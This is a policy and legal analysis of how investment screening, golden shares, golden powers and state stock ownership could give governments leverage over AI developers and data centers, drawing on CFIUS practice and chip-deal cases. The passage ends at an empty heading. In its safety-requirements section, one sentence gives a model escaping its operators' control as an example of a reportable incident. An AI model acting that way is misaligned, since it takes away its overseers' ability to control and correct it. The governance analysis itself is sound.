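# Investment screening, golden shares and golden powers as levers over AI developers and data centers

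## How ownership gives a government influence over AI companies

Investment screening, golden shares and golden powers are legal tools that let a government influence a company's ownership or major decisions. In investment screening, a government reviews a purchase of shares or assets and can clear it, attach conditions to it, block it or unwind it. A golden share is a special share, often just one, that gives a government vetoes or appointment rights far beyond the share's economic value. A golden power is a government's statutory right to veto or attach conditions to certain deals and decisions of companies in strategic sectors, even if it owns no shares in them. Governments can also buy ordinary stock.

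States built these tools for industries such as telephone networks, energy and arms, then applied them to semiconductor companies and, recently, to AI companies. Whether governments could use ownership to make AI companies meet safety requirements depends on the industry's structure and on who owns which companies.

### From chips to models

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust step by step as they process training data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute (the chips and data centers that do the calculating) as the three technical inputs to a model.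 Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialized chips in one cluster.

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design those chips but do not manufacture them. TSMC of Taiwan has an estimated 90 percent of the market for manufacturing the most advanced AI chips, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *America, Incorporated*. A data center operator, typically a cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, buys the chips and houses them in buildings with enough power and cooling to run them. Google also designs chips and trains its own models, so it covers most of the chain itself.

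Other developers mostly rent their computing capacity. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing showed $417 billion in future leases of compute and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, and owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. The cloud companies have also come to depend on the developers. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 30, 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). The cloud companies also resell the models, and about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through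 their marketplaces.

Data center operators do not always own the property they use. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft listed 112 million square feet of property worldwide, including offices and data centers, and leased almost half of it. One company can own a data center's building, another can own the chips inside and a third can use the data center, and any of the three can change without the others.

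For a government that wants influence over AI, hardware is the most tangible thing to control. Sastry and colleagues argue that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to control, while compute can be detected, counted and withheld, and comes from a very concentrated supply chain. But they add that some specialized systems with dangerous abilities need little compute, and that better algorithms reduce the amount a given ability requires. Still, a government with influence over a data center operator has some influence over every developer that rents there.

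### Shares, votes, boards and charters

A share is a part of the ownership of a company, and it normally carries a claim on profits and a vote at shareholders' meetings. Shareholders vote mainly to elect the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. An investor with a big enough stake can often negotiate a board seat, meaning the right to name one of the directors. A seat provides information and one vote among perhaps ten, so it does not give the investor control of the company. Under American law, even a director chosen by one investor owes loyalty to the company and its shareholders generally.

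A company's charter, its founding document, sets out the classes of shares and the rights of each class, and changing it usually takes a shareholder vote. If the company fails, its creditors are paid first, then holders of preferred shares, then holders of ordinary shares, which Americans call common stock. Investors who buy preferred shares in young companies often negotiate vetoes as well. In February 2026, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to buy $30 billion of preferred shares in OpenAI that convert to common shares if OpenAI lists on a stock exchange (SoftBank, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026).

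Investors can also hold instruments that may later become shares. Amazon holds convertible notes from Anthropic, which are loans that can turn into stock. Lichtenberg reports that full conversion would raise Amazon's stake in Anthropic from 14.6% to 23.6%, though the notes can convert only while that stake is at or below 12%. Anyone writing a rule based on shareholdings has to decide how to treat such instruments.

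A shareholder's voting power need not match its share of the equity. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but neither stake carries votes. The seven founders together own 12.6% of the equity, yet a single special share gives them 50.1% of the votes, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). This arrangement is legally similar to a golden share. Company law already lets one share outweigh billions of others, and a golden share is such a share held by a government.

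### Who owns the main companies

Shares in the big cloud companies and chip makers trade on stock exchanges, and their ownership is mostly scattered. Microsoft counted 74,199 registered holders of its stock in July 2026, and many more people own it through brokers and funds. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are listed too, but their founders hold shares with ten votes each.

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. Seven of its suppliers (Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC) bought shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the public offering, so companies from every stage of the AI supply chain now own part of a frontier developer. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

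The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business. It appoints every director and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Sales of new shares in 2026 have since diluted the stakes of shareholders who did not buy more. The foundation's holding was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Part of Microsoft's influence comes from the 2025 deal, which kept its access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 (Fortune, 2025).

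SoftBank is the largest foreign owner discussed here. It paid the last $10 billion instalment for its OpenAI shares on October 1, 2026, bringing its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to the Chinese business news site 每经网 in *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). SoftBank has also invested in the chip designer Arm, as Kageyama (2026) notes in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*. In December 2025 it agreed to buy DigitalBridge, which invests in data centers, for about $4 billion, Asianet Newsable (2025) reported. Funds owned by foreign states have taken smaller stakes. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI's funding round of October 2024, and the Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's in September 2025.

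None of these outside investors controls a frontier developer. The technology commentator Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, thinks the large American companies stop short of controlling stakes only because control would raise red flags. That is a guess about their motives, and the developers' founders have their own reasons to keep voting control. Whatever the reason, investors have put large sums into these developers while control has stayed with a few founders at Anthropic and a nonprofit board at OpenAI.

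### Four points at which a state can act

When a buyer needs a government's permission to acquire a stake in an AI company, the government can ask for something in return. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a body drawn from several federal departments, reviews such deals. It can refuse to clear a deal until the parties sign a mitigation agreement, a contract in which they accept duties such as security measures and audits. This kind of screening applies only when there is a deal, and in the United States only when the buyer is foreign. SoftBank's purchases are the sort of transaction CFIUS exists to review, but Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are not, because both buyers are American. A developer that raises all its money at home and rents its compute from domestic companies may never give reviewers an occasion to set conditions.

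A special share requires a company to get the government's consent each time it wants to take an action on a specified list. The government's rights last as long as the share does and do not depend on a sale. The difficulty is getting the share. A government can keep one when it privatizes a state company, or demand one as a condition of approving a takeover or providing public money. A private developer that needs neither approval nor money has little reason to issue one. The share also covers only the listed actions, so a veto over moving the headquarters abroad does not help an official who is worried about an untested model.

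Statutory powers over company decisions do not require the company's consent. The legislature names the sectors and the kinds of decision covered, such as a merger or the transfer of a key asset. A company in one of those sectors must notify the government before it goes ahead, and the government can refuse or impose conditions. If the statute is broad enough, this applies even when no foreign buyer is involved. But most such laws are written for corporate transactions, which do not include starting a training run or releasing a model. A legislature that wanted golden powers to cover those decisions would have to add them to the statute.

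Finally, a government can own stock. The United States acquired about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025, and the Defense Department holds 15 percent of MP Materials, which mines rare earths. US officials have also considered a public stake in AI, the subject of Euronews' *Public ownership of AI* (2026). A government that holds ordinary shares has the same rights as other ordinary shareholders, and at Anthropic those rights are weak. Even if a government bought every share on the market, the founders would still have 50.1 percent of the votes. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's essay on the American purchases stresses secure supply chains and a return for taxpayers as the purposes of such stakes. A state that owns stock for the return gains when the company sells more, so it may be reluctant to delay a product for safety tests.

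Direct regulation needs none of these openings. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Neither threshold depends on who owns the developer, and a sale of the company would not change its duties. Conditions imposed through ownership bind one company at a time, and often only the parties know the exact terms. But when no statute gives a regulator authority over AI models, a government may still be able to impose such conditions under existing laws and tailor them to the company. Golden powers are the closest of the four to regulation because a statute creates them, but they also work case by case and leave much to the government's discretion.

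### Five safety requirements

Five duties cover much of what people who worry about advanced AI ask of its developers. An ownership tool that cannot secure any of them does little for safety, whatever else it achieves.

In testing before release, specialists examine a model for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen. In 2024 the British and American governments' AI safety institutes tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The company agreed to the tests, though no law required them.

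Protecting model weights means preventing their theft. Someone who steals the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards. A government might require, for example, that no single employee be able to copy the weights off the company's servers. Those servers are often in a rented data center, so the requirement has to bind the data center's operator as well as the developer.

Incident reporting rules require a company to tell the authorities when something goes wrong, such as a theft of model weights or a model escaping its operators' control. California's SB 53 gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

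An outside audit is a check by someone the company does not control. An auditor could use a developer's test records to confirm that it ran the tests it had described, and ran them on the version it released. Without an audit, a government relies on the developer's own account of how well it has met the other requirements.

The last duty, stopping a training run or a release when ordered, is the hardest to impose. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California left its nonprofit with a veto over new model releases, so in at least one case someone other than the company's managers can block a release. For training, Sastry and colleagues discuss multiparty control, under which a risky run would need more than one party's approval. A halt would also be expensive in a way that a test or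 a report is not, because Anthropic, for example, would still owe Google and Amazon for chips that stood idle.

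## Investment screening: what triggers a review and what conditions it can impose

Investment screening requires a deal, and in the United States, section 721 of the Defense Production Act (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense*) determines which purchases count. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) applies the law and has nine voting members under the Treasury Secretary, including the heads of the State, Defense, Justice and Commerce departments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), Congress wrote the review process into law in 1988, largely because of concern about Japanese purchases of defense suppliers. In 2018 it extended reviews to some minority stakes.

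### Which deals CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any merger or purchase that could give a foreign person control of a US business. The US Code defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters" at a company, whether or not the holder uses it. The definition sets no percentage threshold, so an investor with 30 percent of the shares might lack control if someone else holds a majority, and an investor with far less might have it through contractual vetoes.

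Below the level of control, CFIUS can review a stake only if the business works with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The stake must also give the foreign investor at least one of the following:

- access to technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, an observer's place there, or the right to nominate a director;
- a say, other than by voting shares, in decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data.

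The statute's list of critical technologies refers to other lists, mainly those the government uses to control exports of weapons and sensitive goods, and does not name artificial intelligence. An AI developer counts as a sensitive business if it makes something on an export control list or holds certain kinds of personal data. A company with hundreds of millions of users may well qualify through its data even if its models are not on any list.

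CFIUS can also review a change in a foreign shareholder's rights, such as when a shareholder with no special rights later negotiates a board seat. It can review arrangements designed to evade the law, and purchases or leases of land near ports and military sites. Foreigners who invest through an American-run fund generally avoid review if they cannot control the fund's decisions and have no access to technical secrets.

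### From filing to presidential decision

Most filings are voluntary. The parties must file if an investor with substantial foreign government ownership acquires a substantial interest in a sensitive business, and in certain deals where the business makes technology that needs an export license. Other buyers file to get a "safe harbor", meaning the government will not normally reopen a deal it has cleared. It can review an unreported deal at any time. In 2025, CFIUS identified thousands of potential unreported deals, investigated 90 and asked for a filing in nine, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). Buyers have to judge for themselves whether the law covers them, because CFIUS gives no advisory opinions on this, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026).

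The parties can file either a declaration or a notice. A declaration is usually no more than five pages, and CFIUS has 30 days to respond. It may clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review of its own, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion. A notice is much longer and starts a 45-day review. The Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat from the buyer, and the agencies consider the business's vulnerabilities and what would follow if the buyer exploited them.

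CFIUS opens an investigation of up to 45 more days if a risk remains, and normally also if a foreign government would gain control. It can extend the investigation once, by 15 days, in extraordinary circumstances. If CFIUS refers the case to the president, he has 15 days to decide. The longest possible case takes 120 days on paper, but cases can last longer because the clock stops when Congress fails to fund the government and restarts from zero when the parties withdraw their notice and file a new one. Funding lapses stopped the clock for more than 120 days in total for cases filed in 2025.

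Only the president can prohibit a deal or order a buyer to sell. To do either, he must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might take action that threatens national security. He must also find that other laws, apart from the main emergency powers statute, do not give him adequate means to deal with the threat. So if Congress gave a regulator strong powers over dangerous AI models, the president would find it harder to justify using section 721 against the same danger. The Congressional Research Service counts 11 prohibitions since 1990, two of which the government never enforced.

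### What a condition must address

Few cases reach the president, because the parties usually accept conditions or abandon the deal first. One of the agencies leads negotiations on a mitigation agreement, though CFIUS can also impose conditions without the parties' consent. CFIUS lists typical terms from 2025 in its annual report to Congress. Companies had to separate computer networks, limit who could see certain technology, keep facilities in the United States, appoint security officers approved by the government, and pay for independent audits. The list also includes proxy agreements, under which a foreign owner hands its governance rights to someone acceptable to CFIUS. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) notes that earlier reports had not listed proxy agreements. The text of individual agreements is confidential.

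Several of these terms would help protect model weights, and audits are one of the five safety requirements. But the law lets CFIUS set conditions only to reduce a national security risk "that arises as a result of the covered transaction". CFIUS therefore has to compare the company after the deal with what the company would be without the deal.

Suppose a foreign fund wants a board seat at a developer whose next model could help an amateur make a pathogen. The fund's director might pass technical secrets to a foreign government. CFIUS could keep that director out of meetings about model design, or require the company to store its weights where the fund's staff cannot reach them. It would have much more trouble requiring tests for biological dangers before release, because the deal does not create those dangers. The model would be just as useful to the amateur if the fund had never invested.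 CFIUS would have the same trouble ordering the company to stop a training run, unless the run depends on the foreign investor.

CFIUS could argue that a deal would increase an existing danger because the new owner would cut the security budget or push for earlier releases. Parties who are anxious to close might also accept a condition with a doubtful legal basis, and would then have little reason to challenge it. But CFIUS must support each condition with a written analysis of the risk, and must consider whether the government can verify and enforce compliance. A duty to log every access to the weights would be easier to verify and enforce than a promise to build safe models.

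### What the courts will review

Companies can ask a court to review how the government reached its decision, but they cannot challenge the president's judgment about national security. The leading case began in 2012, when Ralls Corporation, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a naval installation without first asking for clearance. CFIUS restricted access to the sites and stopped construction, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell.

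Ralls sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014) that the order had taken the company's property without due process of law. Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) explains that this was the first time an appeals court had required the government to disclose some of its evidence in such a case. The government had to tell Ralls what action it was taking, show it the unclassified evidence, and let it reply. It could still withhold classified material, the legal news site JD Supra reported. In November 2014, a lower court ordered CFIUS to hand over the unclassified findings and issue a new recommendation after Ralls had responded, according to Daly's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls* (2014).

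The ruling may help fewer buyers than it seems to. Ralls already owned the wind farms, whereas most buyers notify CFIUS before closing, when their property rights still depend on approval. Debevoise & Plimpton's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) raised this doubt within days. More recently, a federal court rejected the due process arguments of Suirui, a Chinese group that President Trump had ordered to sell an American maker of audiovisual equipment. Kirkland & Ellis advise clients to assume that their practical remedy is to negotiate with CFIUS. That gives the government leverage when it proposes conditions, including ones that push the limits of its statutory authority.

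### How often deals end in conditions

CFIUS received 207 notices in 2025 and investigated 114 of them. The parties withdrew 61, usually after CFIUS told them the deal posed a risk and they wanted more time to consider the terms. They refiled 51 of these and abandoned the other ten deals, seven because of the security concerns and three for commercial reasons.

Mitigation agreements have become less common. The table combines official totals with the count of conditional clearances in Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026).

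| Year | Notices | Investigations | Cleared with a mitigation agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 286 | 163 | 41 (14%) |
| 2023 | 233 | 128 | 35 (15%) |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 16 (8%) |
| 2025 | 207 | 114 | 15 (7%) |

Some accounts put the 2025 figure at 12 percent, which is also correct but covers all 25 notices to which CFIUS applied any kind of measure. Besides the 15 clearances, CFIUS made two agreements with parties who had abandoned their deals, set conditions for five other abandonments, and used temporary measures during review in three cases. Measured this way, the rate did not change between 2024 and 2025. Both percentages also count a deal twice if the parties withdrew and refiled. Kirkland & Ellis correct for this and find that 9 percent of separate transactions cleared with conditions. The 15 clearances are the most useful number for anyone hoping to attach lasting duties to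 AI investments, because only those deals went ahead under an agreement.

Government policy now discourages long mitigation agreements. In the White House's *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025), President Trump promised to end "open-ended" agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries, which include China and Russia. He wrote that mitigation agreements in general should consist of "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time". Latham & Watkins' *White House Issues America First Investment Policy* (2025) suggested that officials might therefore prohibit more deals, since they would have fewer ways to make a risky one acceptable.

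The memorandum cannot explain the whole decline, because the number of agreements had already fallen by more than half in 2024, before Trump took office. But officials seem to have changed their approach since. The Justice Department, which leads many reviews involving personal data, mitigated 14 percent of its cases in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Covington (2026). That was less than half its average for the previous five years.

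This policy fits badly with safety requirements. Testing each new model, reporting incidents and submitting to audits continue for as long as a company builds models, so they are the sort of "perpetual" obligation that the memorandum criticizes, unlike a one-time task such as separating two networks by a given date. A later president could drop the policy without Congress, but the statute would still require CFIUS to review old agreements periodically and to end or amend them when the threat no longer justifies them.

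The same memorandum called for a fast track for investors from allied countries. The Treasury began piloting its Known Investor Program in 2025 and asked for public comments on a permanent version in February 2026. In the pilot, frequent investors supply detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to file. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) stresses that the program does not change which deals CFIUS can review or its deadlines. Covington reports mixed results so far, with heavy paperwork and no clear gain in speed. If the program eventually works, it could matter for AI, since it best suits large repeat investors such as sovereign funds. Investors from the United Arab Emirates alone filed 18 notices in 2025.

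### Britain and the European Union

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, which took effect in January 2022, lets the government review purchases by British and foreign buyers alike. A buyer must notify the government before it crosses 25 percent of the shares or votes in a company that does specified work in any of 17 sectors, including AI. In the AI sector, the rules cover only work on AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A developer of general-purpose models might be covered because of what its models can do, but the rules do not mention such models. In July 2025 the government consulted on new wording for several sectors, including AI and data infrastructure.

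Outside those sectors, ministers can still "call in" a deal that gives the buyer material influence over a company. They can also call in purchases of assets, such as land, equipment and intellectual property, and licenses to use them. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could also review a license that gave someone a copy of a model's weights. American screening law focuses on businesses and land and has no equivalent general power over assets.

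British ministers consider the target, the buyer and the transaction itself when deciding whether to call in a deal, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity. They can then impose conditions, but only to address a national security risk that arises from the acquisition. Although Britain reviews more kinds of deal than the United States, its ministers face much the same difficulty if they want to require safety tests for a danger that existed before the sale.

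In the European Union, national governments screen investments. The EU's new *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) will require all of them to have a screening system that meets minimum standards. It entered into force on July 16, 2026, but applies only from January 17, 2028, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026). The weaker 2019 regulation remains in place until then, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation Reaches the Finish Line* (2026).

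Every EU member state will have to screen foreign investment in a set of sectors including artificial intelligence and digital infrastructure, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments*. The rules also cover foreign investors that buy through an EU subsidiary. The first phase of a review may last up to 45 days. Investors should see only gradual change, because many countries already exceed the regulation's minimum requirements, according to Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026). National authorities will have at least 15 months after completion, and up to five years in some countries, to reopen deals that nobody notified, according to Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026). Each government will still make its own decisions, so one member state could attach conditions to a stake in an AI developer that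 another would approve without conditions.

### Testing the definitions on AI companies

Sovereign funds often want a financial return and no role in management. If a Gulf state's fund buys non-voting shares in an American developer and gets no board role, technical information or say in decisions, CFIUS has no jurisdiction over the purchase, however large the sum. The White House memorandum expressly welcomes such passive stakes. A board observer seat would be enough to give CFIUS jurisdiction. SoftBank's stake in OpenAI is harder to classify. Because the foundation appoints every director, the size of the stake is a poor guide to SoftBank's influence, and CFIUS's jurisdiction would depend on the other rights in SoftBank's contracts. In Britain, a fund that passed 25 percent of the shares might have to notify the government even if those shares carried no votes.

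A stock market listing is not itself a foreign purchase. Foreign investors who later buy small holdings on the exchange get no board seat or private technical information, and CFIUS's rules exempt purely passive purchases of up to 10 percent of a company's voting shares from review as acquisitions of control. That exemption would not cover a foreign company that used the exchange to build a controlling stake. Taiwan's TSMC cannot have gained control of Anthropic when it bought Anthropic shares, because the founders hold a majority of the votes. CFIUS could review that purchase only if it came with one of the special rights. Listing also lets a developer raise money from thousands of investors who never negotiate such rights, so fewer investments are open to review.

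The gap is bigger for new data centers. CFIUS may review a foreign company's purchase of an American data center operator, but a foreign company that builds its own facility acquires no existing business. Under an example in CFIUS's regulations, reproduced by the trade information site CustomsMobile, such a greenfield investment falls outside the rules on foreign control, though the rules on land may still apply, depending on the location. In 2024 President Biden ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up land it had planned to use for cryptocurrency mining, which also requires buildings full of computers, because the land was near an Air Force base. Two years earlier the Treasury had concluded that CFIUS could not review a Chinese firm's land purchase near a different base, in North Dakota. The Treasury has since added more bases to the list of sites near which CFIUS can review land purchases.

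Trump's 2025 memorandum proposed stronger powers over greenfield investments, in consultation with Congress. A White House strategy of August 2026 aims only to "monitor" greenfield investments that pose especially high risks, according to Covington. A foreign AI company that only rents computing time in an American data center buys neither a business nor land, so neither set of rules applies to it.

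Neither the EU's new regulation nor American law covers a developer whose investors are all domestic. Britain could review the sale of such a company to a British buyer. But if the founders keep their shares and fund the next training run from revenue, even the British government has no acquisition to call in for review.

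## Blocked and reversed semiconductor deals

The American power to prohibit foreign purchases of American companies grew out of a chip deal that officials disliked but had no simple way to stop. In October 1986 the Japanese computer maker Fujitsu agreed to buy 80 percent of Fairchild Semiconductor, one of Silicon Valley's founding companies, for roughly $200 million. The commerce and defense secretaries objected because they feared the Pentagon would come to depend on Japan for fast chips and resented how few American supercomputers Japan bought. Fairchild already had a foreign owner, the French-controlled oil services company Schlumberger.

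President Reagan could have blocked Fujitsu's purchase of Fairchild under his emergency powers, but he would have had to declare a national emergency over an ally's investment. Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987 under political pressure, and National Semiconductor, an American rival, bought Fairchild later that year for $122 million. In 1988 Congress gave the president the power to block foreign acquisitions like the one Fujitsu had proposed.

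Fairchild later became independent again. In 2016 it turned down $21.70 a share from a Chinese group because its board doubted that CFIUS would clear the deal, and it accepted $20 from the American company ON Semiconductor. This time the government didn't have to issue an order or open a review to keep Fairchild out of foreign hands.

President Trump formally blocked the sale of Lattice Semiconductor in September 2017, six months before he stopped Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm. Canyon Bridge, a California investment fund with money from the Chinese state, had agreed to buy the Oregon company for $1.3 billion. Lattice designs chips that customers can reprogram. The administration worried that Lattice's intellectual property would pass to the buyer and that the Chinese government was backing the purchase. It also wanted a trustworthy supply of chips for its own use. The companies had filed with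 CFIUS three times and offered extensive mitigation terms, but the White House concluded that no terms would remove the risk.

The American order kept Lattice independent, but it did not stop Canyon Bridge from buying chip technology in a country with weaker rules. Within two weeks of the order, Canyon Bridge agreed to buy Imagination Technologies, a British designer of graphics chips, for £550 million. The purchase went through, more than four years before Britain's present screening law took effect. In 2020 Canyon Bridge's Chinese state investor tried to put four directors on Imagination's board, but dropped the attempt after British politicians objected.

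### Newport Wafer Fab

On November 16, 2022, British ministers ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of Newport Wafer Fab in south Wales, the country's largest chip plant. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple, cheap chips that belongs to the Chinese electronics group Wingtech, had held 14 percent of the plant and bought the rest on July 5, 2021. The National Security and Investment Act took effect six months after the purchase, but it lets ministers review deals completed since November 2020, and they called this one in in May 2022. The case was the Act's first test on a chip factory, and the South China Morning Post reported that it was the first time ministers had used the Act to reject a deal retrospectively.

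The UK government's *Publication of notice of Final Order* (2022) gives two grounds, neither based on anything Nexperia had done at the Newport plant. The first was that the plant might resume work on compound semiconductors, and ministers thought this could undermine British capabilities. These chips are made from combinations of elements such as gallium and nitrogen, and are useful in radar and power electronics. The second was the plant's location in a cluster of chip companies. Nexperia might gain access to the cluster's expertise, and its presence might keep the cluster out of future national security projects.

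Nexperia said it was "shocked", rejected the security concerns and promised to appeal. It also complained that ministers had ignored its proposed remedies. It said it had offered to stay out of compound semiconductors and to give the government a direct part in managing the plant. That offer would have given ministers influence over how the plant operated, but they wanted a different owner.

Nexperia began a judicial review in early 2023 but sold the plant before any court ruled. The first judgment on a forced sale under the Act came in November 2024, when the High Court upheld an order that made LetterOne, an investment company with Russian founders, sell a British broadband business.

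Vishay Intertechnology, an American chip maker, agreed in November 2023 to buy the Newport site, which had about 500 employees, for £144 million in cash, according to City AM's *Approval for £144m US takeover of UK’s largest microchip plant Nexperia*. Ministers reviewed that sale too and imposed an order on it that took effect on February 29, 2024, according to the UK government's *Acquisition of Neptune 6 Ltd by Siliconix Inc* (2024), which uses the names of the plant's holding company and Vishay's subsidiary. Vishay completed the purchase in March, according to Semiconductor Today, 32 months after Nexperia took full ownership.

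### Emcore's chip business

The United States took 20 months to reverse a much smaller deal. On April 30, 2024, HieFo, a Delaware company controlled by a Chinese citizen, bought the chip business of Emcore, a New Jersey aerospace and defense company. The price was $2.9 million, according to Duffy, Slack and colleagues in *Trump Blocks $2.9M Chip Deal Over National Security Concerns*. The business makes chips from indium phosphide, a material used in lasers that send data through optical fiber.

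HieFo notified CFIUS of the deal only after the CFIUS team that looks for unreported deals had investigated, according to the US Treasury's *Statement on the President’s Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests*. CFIUS concluded that HieFo might gain access to Emcore's know-how and divert the supply of chips away from the United States. On January 2, 2026, President Trump gave HieFo 180 days, until July 1, to sell everything it had bought, unless CFIUS extended the deadline. Neither HieFo nor CFIUS appears to have announced a completed sale.

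The White House's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation* requires HieFo, until the sale, to keep outsiders away from the plant and its technical information unless CFIUS approves, and to certify its compliance every week. Officials may inspect HieFo's records and computer networks, question its employees and require audits at no cost to CFIUS. This is about as much access as an AI regulator could want, but it does not give the government a lasting role in the plant, because the duties exist to keep the business intact for its next owner and to check that HieFo leaves.

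The order also requires HieFo to certify that it has destroyed or handed over every copy of the intellectual property, and CFIUS can audit that claim. Late reversals are weak on this point because engineers cannot return what they have learned in 20 months, and it is very hard to prove that no copy of a file survives. AI model weights are also files, so a government that forced a foreign owner to sell an AI developer after the acquisition closed could recover the shares and offices without knowing who still had copies of the model.

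### The Dutch order at Nexperia

In 2025 the Dutch government had difficulties with Nexperia, a company headquartered in Nijmegen. Wingtech has owned Nexperia indirectly since 2019, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*. Officials could not use the Dutch screening law to reopen Wingtech's purchase because the law, which took effect in 2023, reaches back only to September 2020. Since late 2023 they had relied on voluntary talks with the company about economic security.

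The economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, then received what he considered serious signs of misconduct by Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also founded Wingtech. His letter to parliament of October 14, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), alleged that Zhang was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company of his own, outside the Nexperia group. A second letter under the same title, dated November 19, added that there were plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites once enough knowledge had been transferred elsewhere.

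On September 30 Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for keeping essential goods available in an emergency. No minister had used it before, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). His order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or personnel for one year. He could have company decisions "blocked or reversed" if they might harm Nexperia, its future as a European company or Europe's chip supply, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Regular production could continue. Many news reports called this a state takeover, which Karremans denied. He compared the state's role to that of a supervisor who can review decisions and stop harmful ones.

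On September 29 the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a business on its restricted list, which included Nexperia's owner, Wingtech. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to win an exemption. Karremans told parliament that he had acted without instructions from any other country. Both accounts can be true, because the coming American rule gave Nexperia's managers and the ministry reasons to worry even if no one in Washington asked for the order.

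On October 1 several of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding still owns the shares but has lost its voting majority while the case lasts. Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court (Jha, 2025), but the measures were still in place a year later.

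In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation. It found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly. It also saw signs that Zhang had changed strategy without consulting colleagues, restricted European managers' powers and stopped keeping agreements with the ministry, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. These are reasons for doubt, but the court has not yet decided whether there was mismanagement.

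The court's measures did more to change who ran Nexperia than the minister's order did. The order let Karremans block decisions, while the court removed the man who was making them and took away the owner's votes. The judges acted under ordinary company law, at the request of Nexperia's own directors, and said that the minister's order played no part in their February ruling. A speaker for the Volt party asked in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, whether the 1952 law would have been enough without the court. When Karremans suspended his order, he cited the court's measures as one reason he felt able to.

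### China's export controls and the split

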